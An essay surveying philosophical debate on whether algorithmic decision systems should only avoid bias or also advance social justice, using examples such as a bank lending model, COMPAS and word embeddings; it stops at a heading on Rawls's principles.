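# Should AI Systems Avoid Bias or Advance Social Justice?

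## What it means to avoid bias and to advance justice

Banks, employers, hospitals, universities and courts use statistical models to help make decisions about people, and many people get search results, text and pictures from models. The designers of these systems have to decide what to aim for. Under the bias-avoidance aim, a system should be free of wrongful bias but need not correct injustice it did not cause. Under the more ambitious justice aim, designers should build the system to reduce injustice in society, including injustice that predates the system. The two aims often call for the same design. For example, face recognition software that fails on dark-skinned women is bad under either aim. They call for different designs when a system accurately describes an unjust world.

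Muralidharan and colleagues describe such a case, Bank Loan, in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*. A bank's lending algorithm is less likely to approve members of an ethnic minority than members of the dominant group. The gap adds to racial inequality in wealth, but it disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Because of discrimination and other injustices in schooling, housing and work, members of the minority do worse on those measures and really are less likely to repay a given loan.

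People who look only at the algorithm's predictions will say it is unbiased because the predictions are accurate, but those who look at where the credit histories came from, or at how the refusals affect the minority's wealth, may say it is biased. Whether the lender should act is a separate question. The lender could believe its algorithm is unbiased and still lend more to the minority to narrow the wealth gap. It could also concede some sort of bias but argue that the government that let the schools decay is responsible for repair.

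The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes cases like Bank Loan, where accurate data reflect an unjust world, from cases where the data are faulty. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by references from their former bosses, and those bosses called women unreliable for absences that they forgave in men. A model built on the references will repeat the mistake. Better data would fix this, and people on both sides of the debate would want that done. Better data would change nothing in Bank Loan, because the model's data are already accurate.

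### Bias as departure from a standard

In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) use "bias" for any systematic deviation from a standard, whether in an algorithm's output, performance or effects. The standard may be statistical, legal or moral, and deviating from it isn't necessarily wrong. Their running example is a model that a university uses to predict "student success", and the same code can be biased at one university but not at another. The model's predictions are statistically biased if they deviate systematically from the record of past students, and morally biased if they depend illegitimately on a student's gender.

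Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, object to an earlier, looser version of this definition, on which bias is any deviation from a standard. Under that version, every crime would be a bias, and so would an athlete's poor performance at a tryout. They prefer the philosopher Thomas Kelly's proposal that a bias is a violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context, so that results one might expect to match do not. Many asymmetries are harmless, such as a language model linking "male" more closely than "female" to "prostate". But Waters and Honenberger consider it an unacceptable bias if the model links "male" more closely than "female" to "doctor". In their view, a bias becomes unacceptable when it makes a model represent its subject less accurately, distributes resources unfairly, or violates a valid rule of reasoning, though the context can excuse even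 these biases.

The choice between these definitions makes little difference in the bank's case. Whether the algorithm is biased depends on the standard used to judge it. It is unbiased when judged by the record of who repays, but biased if the standard is that lenders should approve both groups at the same rate.

In ordinary speech, "biased" is an accusation. Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish a descriptive sense of the word from a normative one. An algorithm is biased in the descriptive sense if it predicts more accurately for one group than for another. It is biased in the normative sense if that difference also makes it wrong, in at least one respect, to use the algorithm on everyone alike. Calling an algorithm biased in the normative sense means demanding that somebody fix it, and they hold that anyone who makes such a demand in public must justify it in a way that no reasonable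 person would reject.

A system that repairs past unfairness is biased in the neutral sense, because it deliberately treats people differently. Waters and Honenberger list this among the biases that are usually good, and think designers should keep or even strengthen it as long as it doesn't create more serious problems than it solves. Fazelpour and Danks similarly observe that the usual technical methods for removing moral bias work by adding statistical bias. So people who want AI to advance justice are not asking for less bias by every standard.

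### The statistical measures

Many of the standards that computer scientists propose compare a ratio across groups, and the ratios differ mostly in the denominator. *Parity Measures*, an online text, sorts them by whether they divide by everybody, by the people for whom the model predicts the trait, or by those who actually have it or those who actually lack it. In an invented example, a university has 1,000 students, of whom 100 will drop out unless somebody helps them. Its model flags 150 students as likely to drop out and is right about 80 of them.

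| Measure | Ratio | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people with the trait ÷ everybody | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| Selection rate | people the model flags ÷ everybody | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% |
| Accuracy | people the model classifies correctly ÷ everybody | 910 ÷ 1,000 = 91% |
| True positive rate | people with the trait whom the model flags ÷ all people with the trait | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| False negative rate | people with the trait whom the model misses ÷ all people with the trait | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
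| False positive rate | people without the trait whom the model flags ÷ all people without the trait | 70 ÷ 900 = 7.8% |
| Positive predictive value | flagged people who have the trait ÷ all flagged people | 80 ÷ 150 = 53% |

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, which divides the same 70 students by the 150 the model flags, giving 47 per cent. A university could truthfully report either number about the same mistakes. Accuracy can mislead too. A model that predicted that nobody would drop out would be 90 per cent accurate here but useless. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, makes the same point with a classifier that always predicts no fatal traffic accident. In lending, the predicted trait, repayment, is desirable, and "flagging" an applicant means approving the loan, so the true positive rate is the bank's approval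 rate among applicants who would repay.

A designer turns a measure into a standard of fairness by requiring it to be the same in every group. Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, mean that the bank approves the same share of each group, whatever the base rates. Equal true positive rates mean that the bank approves the same share of the people in each group who would succeed. Equal error rates also require false positive rates to match. Calibration applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. It requires that, in each group, the proportion of people with a given score who have the trait equals that score, so nine in ten people with a score of 0.9 should have the trait.

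These standards conflict when two groups have different base rates. Fazelpour and Danks explain that a model then cannot match the groups on both predictive value and error rates, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an exception for a model that never errs. The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a score of the risk of reoffending that many US states and localities use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Waters and Honenberger interpret the case as one in which COMPAS met one standard of fairness and violated another. People could therefore accept the same data and still disagree about whether COMPAS was biased.

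### Distributive, corrective and structural justice

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, distributive justice concerns how someone should divide goods among many claimants, by a criterion such as equality, desert or need. Philosophers disagree about the criterion, and their choice affects whether they judge an algorithm just. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine software that screens diabetics for a serious eye disease. Human graders catch 90 per cent of cases, while the software catches 97 per cent among members of one ethnic group and 100 per cent among everybody else. A strict egalitarian, who thinks any inequality is wrong all things considered, has to reject the software even though it finds more cases in both groups than human graders do. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to gains for the worst off, may accept it and ask the developers to keep improving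 it. A sufficientarian, who wants everyone to reach some threshold, would not necessarily find it unjust, and neither would a libertarian, who objects only to shares that come from force, theft or deception.

Corrective justice holds between a wrongdoer and a victim. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he must return it, even if Alice was richer than she deserved to be or a wealthier third person could more easily buy her another. In Bank Loan, a rejected applicant has a corrective claim against the bank if the bank wronged her, say by refusing her a mortgage years ago because of her race. If a bad school disadvantaged her instead, her claim is against whoever was responsible for the school.

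Structural injustice is unjust disadvantage that institutions and ordinary conduct produce together, often with no single wrongdoer. Iris Marion Young, the philosopher who is the idea's leading proponent, described a single mother who becomes homeless through a series of permissible market transactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Estlund objected in 2024 that calling something an injustice expresses a grievance, which makes sense only against a culpable agent; Collins published a reply in 2025. Even people who accept the idea can doubt that everyone who contributes does wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of home owners without racial animus who sell early because they expect other people's racism to lower prices. Their sales help to re-create segregation, but it is hard to say that morality requires them to keep a house that is losing value. Much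 of the conflict between avoiding bias and advancing justice is over whether a bank is in the same position as those home owners or has duties that a family lacks.

Anyone who accepts the aim of advancing justice still has to say which conception of justice they mean. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) take six conceptions from Western philosophy and consider what might replace COMPAS under each. A utilitarian would weigh the harm of detention against the harm of release, and would build something close to the existing system because forecasts of reoffending help estimate the harm of release. A socialist system would assess needs, including those of a child whose only parent is in jail. Under the paper's version of social justice, marginalised groups state their own needs and have them met, so the affected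 groups would help decide what the system measures and whether courts use it at all. A market conception would put a price on liberty, as American bail already does. The alternatives are sketches that nobody has built, but they have so little in common that an instruction to "make it just" would give an engineer almost no guidance.

AI can also cause different kinds of injustice. A harm of allocation deprives people of a good or an opportunity, such as a loan, a job or release on bail. A harm of representation occurs when a system depicts a group unjustly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Safiya Noble's finding that searches for "Black girls" returned largely pornography, and Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25 per cent more likely to return something about an arrest record. Some scholars object to such results even if the statistics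 behind a stereotype are true. Most of the measures in the table do not apply to harms of representation, because a picture of a doctor, for example, has no false positive rate. Designers still have to choose between the aims, since an image generator can show women as often as they occur among real doctors, or more often in the hope of changing who becomes one.

### From accurate prediction to not building the system

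The least ambitious thing a designer can aim at is accurate prediction. The bank in Bank Loan has it already.

A designer may also keep group membership out of the model to avoid disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. By itself this does little, because other data stand in for the missing trait, as postal codes do for race in the United States. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that visiting the website Pinterest was only slightly correlated with being female, but that many such weak signals together identify gender with high accuracy, so a model trained without the gender column can make essentially the same predictions as one trained with it. Fazelpour and Danks add that leaving group membership out can hurt smaller groups, because learning algorithms tend to give most weight to whatever predicts well for the majority.

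Equalizing error rates is more demanding than the previous aim and in tension with it, because comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. Waters and Honenberger think this standard may suit decisions in which a mistake is particularly damaging, such as pre-trial release and loans. They would reserve equal selection rates for goods that should not depend on any feature of the recipient, such as stimulus payments to all citizens.

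Equal selection rates can serve either aim. If the aim is to avoid bias, a gap between groups is a reason to look for a fault, particularly disparate impact, in which a rule that does not mention a protected trait burdens one group more without adequate justification. A gap with a good justification may remain. If the aim is to advance justice, closing the gap can be a goal in itself, even when the gap is justified, because past wrongs may have produced the facts that justify it.

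Algorithms can go further by helping to repair past wrongs. An affirmative algorithm deliberately gives priority to members of historically marginalised groups. A reparative algorithm is designed more narrowly to redress a specific past wrong for the people who bear its effects, which brings it close to corrective justice. With either, the bank may select members of the minority at a higher rate than others.

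An even more ambitious approach is to change the institution that uses the model. Fazelpour and Danks argue that where bias is deeply entrenched, the right response is often to fix the underlying problem rather than adjust the mathematics. If racism holds students back at a university, its effects will appear in the university's data, and the university could keep correcting the predictions without reducing the racism. The university has some power over its own conduct, but a bank has much less over the schools and employers that shaped its applicants.

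Finally, a designer can decline to build the system. Fazelpour and Danks think this is much too hasty as a general policy, because even a biased algorithm can be better than the human practice it replaces, and the conflict between statistical standards may arise in any structured way of deciding, human or mechanical. Refusing to build a particular system is easier to defend. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka suggest that, on a rights-based conception of justice, there may be no legitimate way to design COMPAS, because defendants cannot contest a forecast of the future as they can an accusation about the past.

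The more ambitious aims in this range can conflict with the less ambitious ones. A bank that equalises its selection rates across racial groups may have to consider race after deciding not to, and may approve some applicants it would reject if it followed an accurate forecast.

### How the aim enters with the target

Fazelpour and Danks argue that developers nearly always tune an algorithm to do well by some measure, and so have decided what counts as doing well before anyone uses it. This is their answer to the objection that an algorithm is only mathematics and that values come in when people use it, as with a hammer. The developers' decision starts with the target, the quantity that the model predicts.

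Suppose a university wants to predict student success. It must first decide what to measure, such as grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of a graduate's employer or a graduate's salary. If it chooses grades, it must also decide which year's grades to use. Suppose minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. If the university bases admission or financial aid on predicted first-year grades, it may turn away more of them than if it predicted second-year grades, even though neither target mentions race and both forecasts could be accurate. If it uses the same code to decide who gets extra support, a student with a low forecast could be given a tutor instead of being rejected. A designer can therefore advance or hinder justice without noticing, before anyone has chosen a fairness measure.

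Some goals are missing from a model's target. For instance, a model that scores students one at a time cannot account for a goal that applies to the student body as a whole, such as diversity. Economists and computer scientists call this omitted payoff bias.

Fazelpour and Danks also argue that different values almost never lead to the same algorithm, whereas in politics people with different values can support the same policy. Two members of a university senate, one concerned with overall retention and the other with students who arrived badly prepared, may both vote to hire tutors. If the policy serves both values, it does not matter how much weight each deserves. A learning algorithm, however, searches for the settings that make a single number, the objective, as large as possible, and the designer's values enter that number as weights. Suppose the objective is wA + (1 − w)B, where A is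 overall retention, B is the success of the badly prepared students, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Unless one model is best for both A and B, changing w will usually change which model maximizes the objective.

The argument rules out an algorithm that is neutral between the values at stake, but some differences in values may still matter little in practice. Two models with slightly different weights will often agree about most students and disagree about those near the cut-off. The number of students they disagree about, and the group most of those students come from, depend on the base rates and on how much the weights differ.

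## Philosophical arguments for aiming only to avoid bias

A bank that aims only to avoid bias is choosing between values just as much as one that aims at justice, so it needs reasons for its choice. Philosophers have offered several, though some of these philosophers do not conclude that designers may ignore injustice.

### Fairness as equal evidence

A lender uses a credit score as evidence about whether an applicant will repay. One argument for the bias-avoidance aim starts from that use:

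1. Fairness requires that a given score be equally good evidence about a person, whichever group the person belongs to.
2. Calibration within groups meets this requirement.
3. Fairness requires no other statistical match between groups.
4. So a lender with calibrated scores is not being unfair merely because it approves fewer members of one group or makes more mistakes about them.

The controversial claim is that fairness requires no other match. Hedden (2021) defends it in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* by looking for an algorithm that is plainly fair but fails the other measures. One such algorithm would be enough to prove the claim, because a fair algorithm must meet every requirement of fairness.

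In Hedden's case, everybody in a population gets a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B, and an algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to predict better, and the rooms play no part in the predictions. Hedden then supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

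| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

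The algorithm makes twice as many mistakes about people in room B because their coins are closer to even and so harder to predict, but it does not treat anyone there unjustly. It violates all eleven measures Hedden tests except calibration. The base rates are equal here, so the well-known conflict between measures when base rates differ does not explain these violations. He adds that the same point holds if the algorithm predicts loan default rather than heads, and even if people have the features it uses because of injustice. As long as people enter the rooms at random, the algorithm is not unfair to them because of their room.

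Hedden gives a brief argument for calibration. If scores were miscalibrated, a lender would have to interpret the same score differently for members of different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He concludes that no statistical measure is necessary for fairness "except perhaps" calibration, and he doubts that calibration is sufficient.

Calibration also often requires no special effort. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove that in many settings ordinary machine learning produces scores that are calibrated by group. They also prove that the closer such scores get to the best possible ones, the more they violate equal error rates and equal selection rates. So if Hedden is right, a bank that predicts well will often have already met the only statistical requirement of fairness.

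Benjamin Eva, another philosopher who links fairness to accuracy, thinks fairness requires less than calibration. In 2022 he proposed base rate tracking, which requires differences between groups in average score to match the differences in their base rates. In his example, an algorithm that scores drivers' risk from their credit records alone gives a risk of 4 in 80 to drivers with good credit and 8 in 80 to drivers with bad credit. Among old drivers the true risks are 2 in 80 and 4 in 80, but among young drivers the risk is 3 in 80 whatever their credit, so the scores are miscalibrated by age. But if the four groups are the same size, old and young drivers have the same average score and the same average risk, and Eva judges the algorithm fair to both. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that base rate tracking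 is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equal error rates in all but trivial cases.

According to Eva's criterion of base rate tracking, it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not, which counts against some attempts to advance justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers airport security as a counterexample. Everybody's bag goes through the scanner although passengers differ in risk, and many people think this uniformity makes the procedure fair.

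The most damaging objection to the argument from equal evidence is in Hu (2024), *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. She argues that calibration does not give a score the same meaning for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose Emily, a white woman aged 20, gets a risk score of 8, and the scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Among white people who score 8, and among 20-year-olds who do, 80 per cent turn out to have the predicted trait. The figure is 67.5 per cent for women who score 8 and 70 per cent for white women aged 20 with that score. To say what Emily's 8 means, somebody has to decide which of these groups is the right one for her. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has no generally accepted solution.

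Calibrating scores for more groups makes them more accurate, but any imperfect predictor will still be miscalibrated for some group, if only the group of people it is wrong about. Hedden might reply that he is concerned only with unfairness to people because of their membership in a particular group. Hu answers that an algorithm combines many features, so a lender who acts only on Emily's score treats her no more as a woman than as a white person or a 20-year-old, and a purely statistical measure cannot show which group membership is responsible for an error.

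If Hu is right, calibration loses its special status, but this does little to support the aim of advancing justice, because her objection applies equally to other group measures when people offer them as protection for individuals. She allows that calibration may be justified in some other way, for example as a sign that something needs investigating. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, which defends Eva's measure, argues that group measures diagnose bias at least as well as measures defined for individuals.

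Other critics object that Hedden's rooms are unlike real social groups. Being in room A did not affect anyone's coin, whereas race has affected where people went to school, what they earn and whether they own a house. Hedden concedes this but replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that fairness does not always require equal error rates between groups. Fairness might still require them between groups that injustice has made unequal. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, hold that standards for predictions can depend on context in this way, and Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden on which morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The philosopher David Grant points out that a poor person who would repay a loan often has few of the features that predict repayment, and so has trouble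 showing that she is an exception in her neighbourhood. Nobody in room B has that problem, because every coin has its own label.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that even calibration is necessary. He argues that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration by itself shows unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

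The critics also lack a complete theory. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns and both burden some groups more than others. Relying on historical crime data shaped by structural injustice seems worse, but the paper argues that existing theories cannot fully explain why. One of these is the theory of compounding injustice, which holds that it is wrong to use the effects of an injustice as a reason to disadvantage its victim again.

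### Leaving injustice to other institutions

Another argument is that injustice matters, but predictors are the wrong place to correct it. Societies do best to pursue each aim where they have the right tools for it. Legislatures, courts and schools have tools for correcting injustice, such as taxes, reparations and better teaching. Since a predictor is a tool for predicting, its designers should make it fair and accurate, and leave correcting injustice to those institutions.

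Hedden illustrates this division of labour with a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city at busy times. The charge reduces traffic but takes a larger share of a poor driver's income than of a rich driver's. Hedden thinks it would be better to keep the simple charge and cut income tax for low earners than to drop the charge or write complicated exemptions, because each policy would then have one purpose. In Bank Loan, the equivalent would be to leave the algorithm unchanged and fix the problems in schools and the labour market that made members of the minority less likely to repay.

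Hedden's version of the argument covers the bank's predictions but not its lending decisions. He separates predictions from the decisions people base on them, and he counts changing the decision rule, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group, as action outside the predictor. So a bank could accept his division of labour, leave its scores unchanged, and still approve members of the minority at a lower score.

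The division of labour also assumes that people can tell which problems should be fixed in the algorithm. In *Fairness*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that the right remedy for algorithmic bias depends on whether the bias is a problem of fairness or of another part of justice. She finds calibration a compelling measure of fairness because it treats like cases alike. The bank should fix miscalibrated scores. But if its scores are calibrated and its refusals still widen the wealth gap, more accurate scores may make matters worse, since a model can gain accuracy by relying on social patterns that keep people at an unjust disadvantage.

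Up to this point her argument could support leaving the predictor alone, but she draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that in an unjust society other values of justice should come before fairness, because fairness has no value without just institutions. *AI and Fairness* (Vogt, 2024) quotes a milder sentence from the same chapter: "without just institutions, fairness is of little moral worth". If fairness has little worth in an unjust society, the bank must still weigh the value of a calibrated score against the harm of widening the gap, but if fairness has no worth there, the bank has nothing to weigh against that harm.

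Vredenburgh recommends, among other things, that designers model structural injustice explicitly and that institutions use weighted lotteries instead of cut-offs. In a weighted lottery for loans, applicants with higher scores would have better odds, but those just below the old cut-off would still have a chance.

The strongest objection to the division of labour is that the other institutions may never act, and Hedden gives reasons to expect this. Reparations may be too controversial to pass. A company that sells software to police departments cannot control how they use it, and a city council cannot rewrite national law. Other institutions also cannot remedy some side effects, such as when a fair algorithm reinforces a stereotype by drawing attention to true statistics about a group. Hedden concludes that we have good reason to modify a fair algorithm or stop using it in at least some such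 cases, but he leaves open whether governments have stricter duties here than companies.

Moreover, a predictor itself affects how advantages are distributed. The congestion charge takes money from poor drivers from its first day, whether or not the tax cut ever comes. Similarly, the bank's refusals help determine who will own a house in ten years, so the bank affects the distribution of wealth even if it chooses not to correct it.

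Lazar and Stone seek a position between "minimalists", who would have engineers think only about model performance and leave social costs to policy-makers, and "maximalists", who would set aside abstract criteria and work on making society just instead of focusing on algorithms. They argue that engineers are responsible for justice in a model's predictions but should be wary of trying to engineer a just society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. By that standard, the bank may have to gather better data on minority applicants whose records are thin, but it would not obviously have to lend to people who are unlikely to repay.

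The strength of the division-of-labour argument therefore depends on the society. In a country that is repairing its schools and compensating victims of discrimination, the bank has a good case for aiming only to predict well. In a country that has done neither for decades, leaving past injustice to the legislature may mean that nobody corrects it. The bank could still object on grounds of authority rather than tools. It could argue that it has no mandate to correct past injustice, and that rules designed to do so would fail the test of public justification, which requires reasons that no reasonable person would reject.

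### The claim not to be judged by group

Another objection to affirmative algorithms is that they wrong the applicants they pass over, because people have a claim to be judged on their own features rather than on their membership in a racial or other group. Suppose a bank lends to members of an ethnic minority who score at least 0.75 but requires 0.80 from everyone else. If two applicants both score 0.78 and only one belongs to the minority, the bank refuses the other, who can say that ethnicity made the difference. The corresponding rule for designers, called anti-classification, is that a model should not use protected traits or close proxies for them.

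The claim needs narrowing, because all statistical prediction involves judging people by their groups. A bank that turns down an applicant for a short credit history is relying on what other people with short credit histories have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposals. Some philosophers would rule out only judgements based on certain groups. Others want decision-makers to use more detailed information, which makes the groups smaller. Benjamin Eidelson would permit generalisations about race and sex if the decision-maker also pays attention to how a person's own choices set her apart. Still others think equality sometimes requires ignoring individual differences. If the claim covered every group, the ordinary algorithm in Bank Loan would be wrong along with the affirmative one. Defenders who limit the claim to traits such as race and sex have to explain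 why those traits are special. The most obvious explanation is that people have used them to oppress others, but it is not clear that this counts against using them to help the oppressed.

Ignoring group membership also leaves correlates such as postal codes in the data. The encyclopedia gives an example from Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, in which an algorithm with no data on applicants' sex predicts who will be a good programmer and counts a mathematics degree in an applicant's favour. But parents and teachers steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that being steered in this way is part of what it is to be a man or a woman in such a society, so the algorithm is using sex after all. Naftali Weinberger disagrees, and thinks we can still separate a trait from its signals and ask what each one causes. On either view, deleting the column for sex does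 not give the woman the judgement she claimed, one that her sex did not affect. The bank cannot delete the correlates too, because without income, education and credit history it would have little left to predict with.

The anti-classification argument can also conflict with the argument from equal evidence. In a variant of his example, Hedden removes the labels from the coins, so all anybody knows is that coins in room A land heads one time in ten and coins in room B three times in ten. To give calibrated scores, the algorithm must use each person's room. If the rooms are the same size and the algorithm ignores them, it has to give everyone a score of 0.2, which is too high for room A and too low for room B. Hedden suggests that this may be a real dilemma, but he is inclined to give up blindness to group membership if one of the two requirements has to go. A designer who wants only to avoid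 bias may therefore have to choose between two kinds of bias.

The objection to judging people by group has force against explicit racial cut-offs, which rejected applicants can reasonably resent, but much less against other ways of pursuing justice. For instance, a university that switches from predicting first-year grades to predicting second-year grades doesn't look at anyone's ethnicity.

### The moral value of accuracy

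Accurate information helps people act well and discover injustice. If designers adjust a system's output to show the world as it ought to be, users lose some of that information. So designers should leave accurate output alone, even when the truth is unpleasant. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) develop this argument for systems that process language, though they accept its conclusion only with exceptions.

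Deery and Bailey distinguish descriptive accuracy, which is matching how things are, from normative correctness, which is matching how things should be. People expect descriptive accuracy from a camera. Deery and Bailey imagine one called the iBlur that blurs anything immoral in the scene. It would hide a shop robber's face, so the picture would be useless to the police.

Their main example is word embeddings, a method that represents each word as a point in a mathematical space according to how people use it in a large body of text. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used such a model to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …", and it produced "homemaker". The result was sexist because the model accurately reflected a pattern in what people write.

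Designers then face a dilemma. If they leave the bias in the model, they may spread it. The output can reach many more people than the original sexist writers did, some of those people will repeat it, and later models will learn from what they write. If designers remove the bias, the model becomes a less accurate guide to how people actually use language. It then performs worse at some tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and researchers lose evidence about sexism. Image searches for "CEO" may present a similar choice. Women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. A user who relied on the new pictures could underestimate how few women had reached the top. However, Deery and Bailey doubt that the search results were accurate to begin with, and if they were not, the change did not sacrifice accuracy.

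Their own solution is to leave the underlying model mostly alone and control its output according to the task. Live captions of a politician's sexist speech have to reproduce it, since voters need to know what he said. A chatbot asked how obedient a wife should be must not give a sexist answer. Software that captions photographs has some freedom, because many different captions are accurate.

One reply to the argument from accuracy is that the systems are often inaccurate. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in 2021 that large language models learn from text in which marginalised people are under-represented, so the models' biases can't be defended as an accurate reflection of how people speak. Deery and Bailey accept that accuracy is no defence in such a case, but point out that a model trained on everything ever written would still be biased, because people have written sexist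 things. A model that is accurate about a whole population can also be wrong about individuals. When Deery and Bailey used Google Translate to translate a Turkish sentence about John's brother, a nurse, into English, it referred to the brother as "she".

Cofone argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and that in hiring, for example, fairer algorithms can often predict better if the employer measures performance properly. An employer could make predictions both fairer and more accurate by no longer relying on prejudiced references. This argument does not help in Bank Loan, where the forecasts are already accurate.

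Even where the dilemma is real, it does not separate the aim of avoiding bias from the aim of advancing justice very sharply. Deery and Bailey treat avoiding bias and promoting social justice as different normative goals and focus on the first, so a designer who does not want to reform society still faces their dilemma. A designer can also sometimes keep the information and change the outcome. A search company could show more women in its pictures of chief executives and print the true percentage beside them. A bank could honestly record its forecast that an applicant is somewhat less likely to repay and still lend her the money.

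## Philosophical arguments for aiming at social justice

Some philosophers think a bank should lend to an applicant even if past injustice has made that person a worse risk. They give different reasons, which lead to different designs for the bank's lending software. Some argue that the bank is part of a social structure that keeps a minority group poor, and that it shares responsibility for changing that structure. Others apply John Rawls's principles of justice to the software because credit strongly affects people's lives. A narrower argument is that the bank makes a past injustice worse when it penalizes the victim for the effects of that injustice. Still others would stop trying to perfect the lending decision and work instead on what comes before and after it, or on repairing the original harm.

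### How a system with no biased part can do harm

In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) adopt Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, in which the processes that hold large groups back also give other people power and opportunities.

In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim retell Young's story of Sandy, a single mother. A developer buys Sandy's building, so she has to move. She cannot afford most flats near her work, so she chooses one 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. Nobody has cheated her or broken the law. Her old landlord may have sold only because he could not afford to maintain the building.

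The algorithm in Bank Loan can play the same part as one of Sandy's landlords. Its records are accurate and it applies one rule to everybody. But members of the minority get fewer loans and buy fewer houses, which leaves them with less wealth to fall back on. The next set of records will then accurately show, once again, that they are worse risks. An auditor who inspected the data, the code and the loan officers separately would find nothing to correct, because the harm comes from the way they combine with schools, wages and house prices.

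*What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) discusses an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. A study of Uber drivers attributed the earnings gap between men and women to experience, speed and location, and concluded that neither the algorithm nor the customers discriminated. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that women may have less experience because harassment drives some of them off the platform, that people judge women more harshly for driving fast, and that fears for their safety keep women away from some lucrative routes. Kong concludes that removing bias from a model achieves only a weak form of fairness. Kong argues that the strong form requires challenging social hierarchy, partly because hierarchy harms people in ways that the distribution of goods doesn't capture, such as when a system portrays one group as inferior.

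Himmelreich and Lim's main example is an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. It predicted medical spending, and Black and white patients with the same score had the same average spending. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Possible reasons for the lower spending include doctors' assumptions, the distance to medical services and patients' distrust of medicine. Structural explanation helps us understand the lower spending, but the designers could have fixed much of the problem without it by predicting illness instead of spending. Bank Loan is harder because the bank wants to predict repayment itself, so it has no better target to switch to.

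Disadvantage can also arise before anyone writes code. Lin and Chen note that in the United States cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. A diagnostic tool for cystic fibrosis could be equally accurate for everyone with the disease and still widen the gap in care.

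In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) doubts that a designer can make things better by distributing benefits fairly. In her example, a technology company's growth pushes up rents in a city, and a low-paid mother named Mandy loses her home. Under public pressure, the company arranges low-interest loans and allocates them with an algorithm that satisfies a measure of equal opportunity. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But rents are still rising and her wages are still low, so she will probably sink into debt. The example is somewhat loaded because the company that offers the loan also caused the eviction, whereas an ordinary bank is less closely involved in its applicants' troubles.

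Young held that people who take part in an unjust structure share responsibility for changing it, even if none of them is to blame. Lin and Chen apply this to everyone involved with an AI system, not only its engineers, and say these people should act together. A designer who agrees has to care not just about choosing the right fairness measure but also about which problems her employer works on, whose data it collects and what happens to people after the system's decision.

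One objection is that individual designers cannot do what justice requires. Balch (2024) argues in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* that redesigning algorithms has achieved so little because economic power dominates how people develop and use them. The largest technology companies fund much of the research, own the most powerful hardware and support the main free software libraries for machine learning. Balch proposes shifting power to the people who use the systems. This argument supports the objection, but it does not excuse the designers' employers, who hold the power that the designers lack.

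### Rawls's principles applied to AI

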